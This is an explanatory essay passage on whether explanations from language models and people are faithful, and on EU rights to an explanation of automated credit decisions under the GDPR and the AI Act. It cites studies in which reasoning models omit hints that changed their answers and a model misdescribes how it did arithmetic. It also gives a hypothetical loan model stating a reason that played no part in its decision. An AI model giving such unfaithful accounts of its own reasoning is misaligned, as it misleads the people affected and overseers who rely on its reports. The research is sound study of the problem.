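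Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning should have included it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, averaged over several kinds of hint.

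These figures resemble the 26% of photograph swaps that people noticed in Johansson and colleagues' choice-blindness experiment, but Chen and colleagues measured something different. They counted how often a model's text mentioned something that had changed its answer, so their method is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's study of stockings.

Both models are old by current standards, and the percentages may be different for newer ones.

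Explanations that models give afterwards can also be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the 1. It had probably learned this explanation from texts in which people explain addition. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have done something similar when they gave the usual reasons for preferring one pair of stockings.

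Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traces where models' descriptions of themselves come from and asks when a model's statement about itself counts as evidence for what it reports. She requires that the statement be about the model that produces it and that it depend on the state it reports.

She studied Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of models whose developers published versions from different stages of training. She examined 66 versions from the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and three from the later stages, in which developers train it to behave as an assistant. She also collected about 90,000 pieces of text from the models and searched their training data.

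The standard statement that an AI is not conscious was almost completely absent from the first body of training text but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers used later. Models' answers also changed with how Šekrst asked the question. When she removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the models largely went back to their earlier behaviour. She concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

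She studied claims about consciousness in small models, with between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so her results don't show how often a large model misreports why it refused a loan. But her condition that a report must depend on what it reports applies there too. Suppose the bank trains its model on thousands of letters that all give "insufficient income" as the reason. The model may then write "insufficient income" whatever led to the refusal, and its explanation would be evidence about the letters rather than the decision.

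If a language model gives low income as its reason for rejecting a loan applicant, an investigator can test that reason for that one applicant. She can raise the income on the application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. She can also change another detail that she knows affects the decision and see whether the stated reason changes too. Psychologists can run similar tests on groups of people, but not on one loan officer's decision. A language model's reasons may be no more reliable than a person's, but people with access to the model can learn more about their reliability.

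### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment that she couldn't afford it.

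CK asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. It also gave her a score indicating very good credit. The phone company had refused her because of poor credit, so the Austrian court had strong reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet had told her.

An expert appointed by that court thought CK needed much more. The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned to each fact, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the formula had produced her score.

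In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people like CK to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

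That would answer CK's counterfactual question, "What would have had to be different for me to get the contract?" She still wouldn't know why Dun & Bradstreet uses those facts, or whether it should. The Court was mainly concerned that people should be able to contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing what led to it.

Like Zerilli and colleagues, the Court thinks that complete technical detail can make an explanation worse. But the words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, so a company can't give a plausible reason that had no effect on the score. Many of the people in the psychology experiments would have failed this test.

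A company may also say that the information is a trade secret. Under the ruling, it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A national law can't exclude trade secrets from the right as a general rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right doesn't require the software to have decided by itself. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

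Applicants may be unable to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act until 2 December 2027, although it appears to apply already. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the amended Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for a list of provisions with other dates, and Article 86 isn't on the list. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and *Article 113* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the rules that classify credit assessment and similar uses as high-risk.

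Neither right covers a loan officer who decides without any software, so European law does treat machines differently, although other laws may require some human decision-makers to give reasons. When an officer considers a model's score and then overrules it, Article 86 may require the bank to explain both what the model contributed and why she departed from it. The bank can check the model's contribution by running the model again, but it has to rely largely on what the officer says about her reasons.
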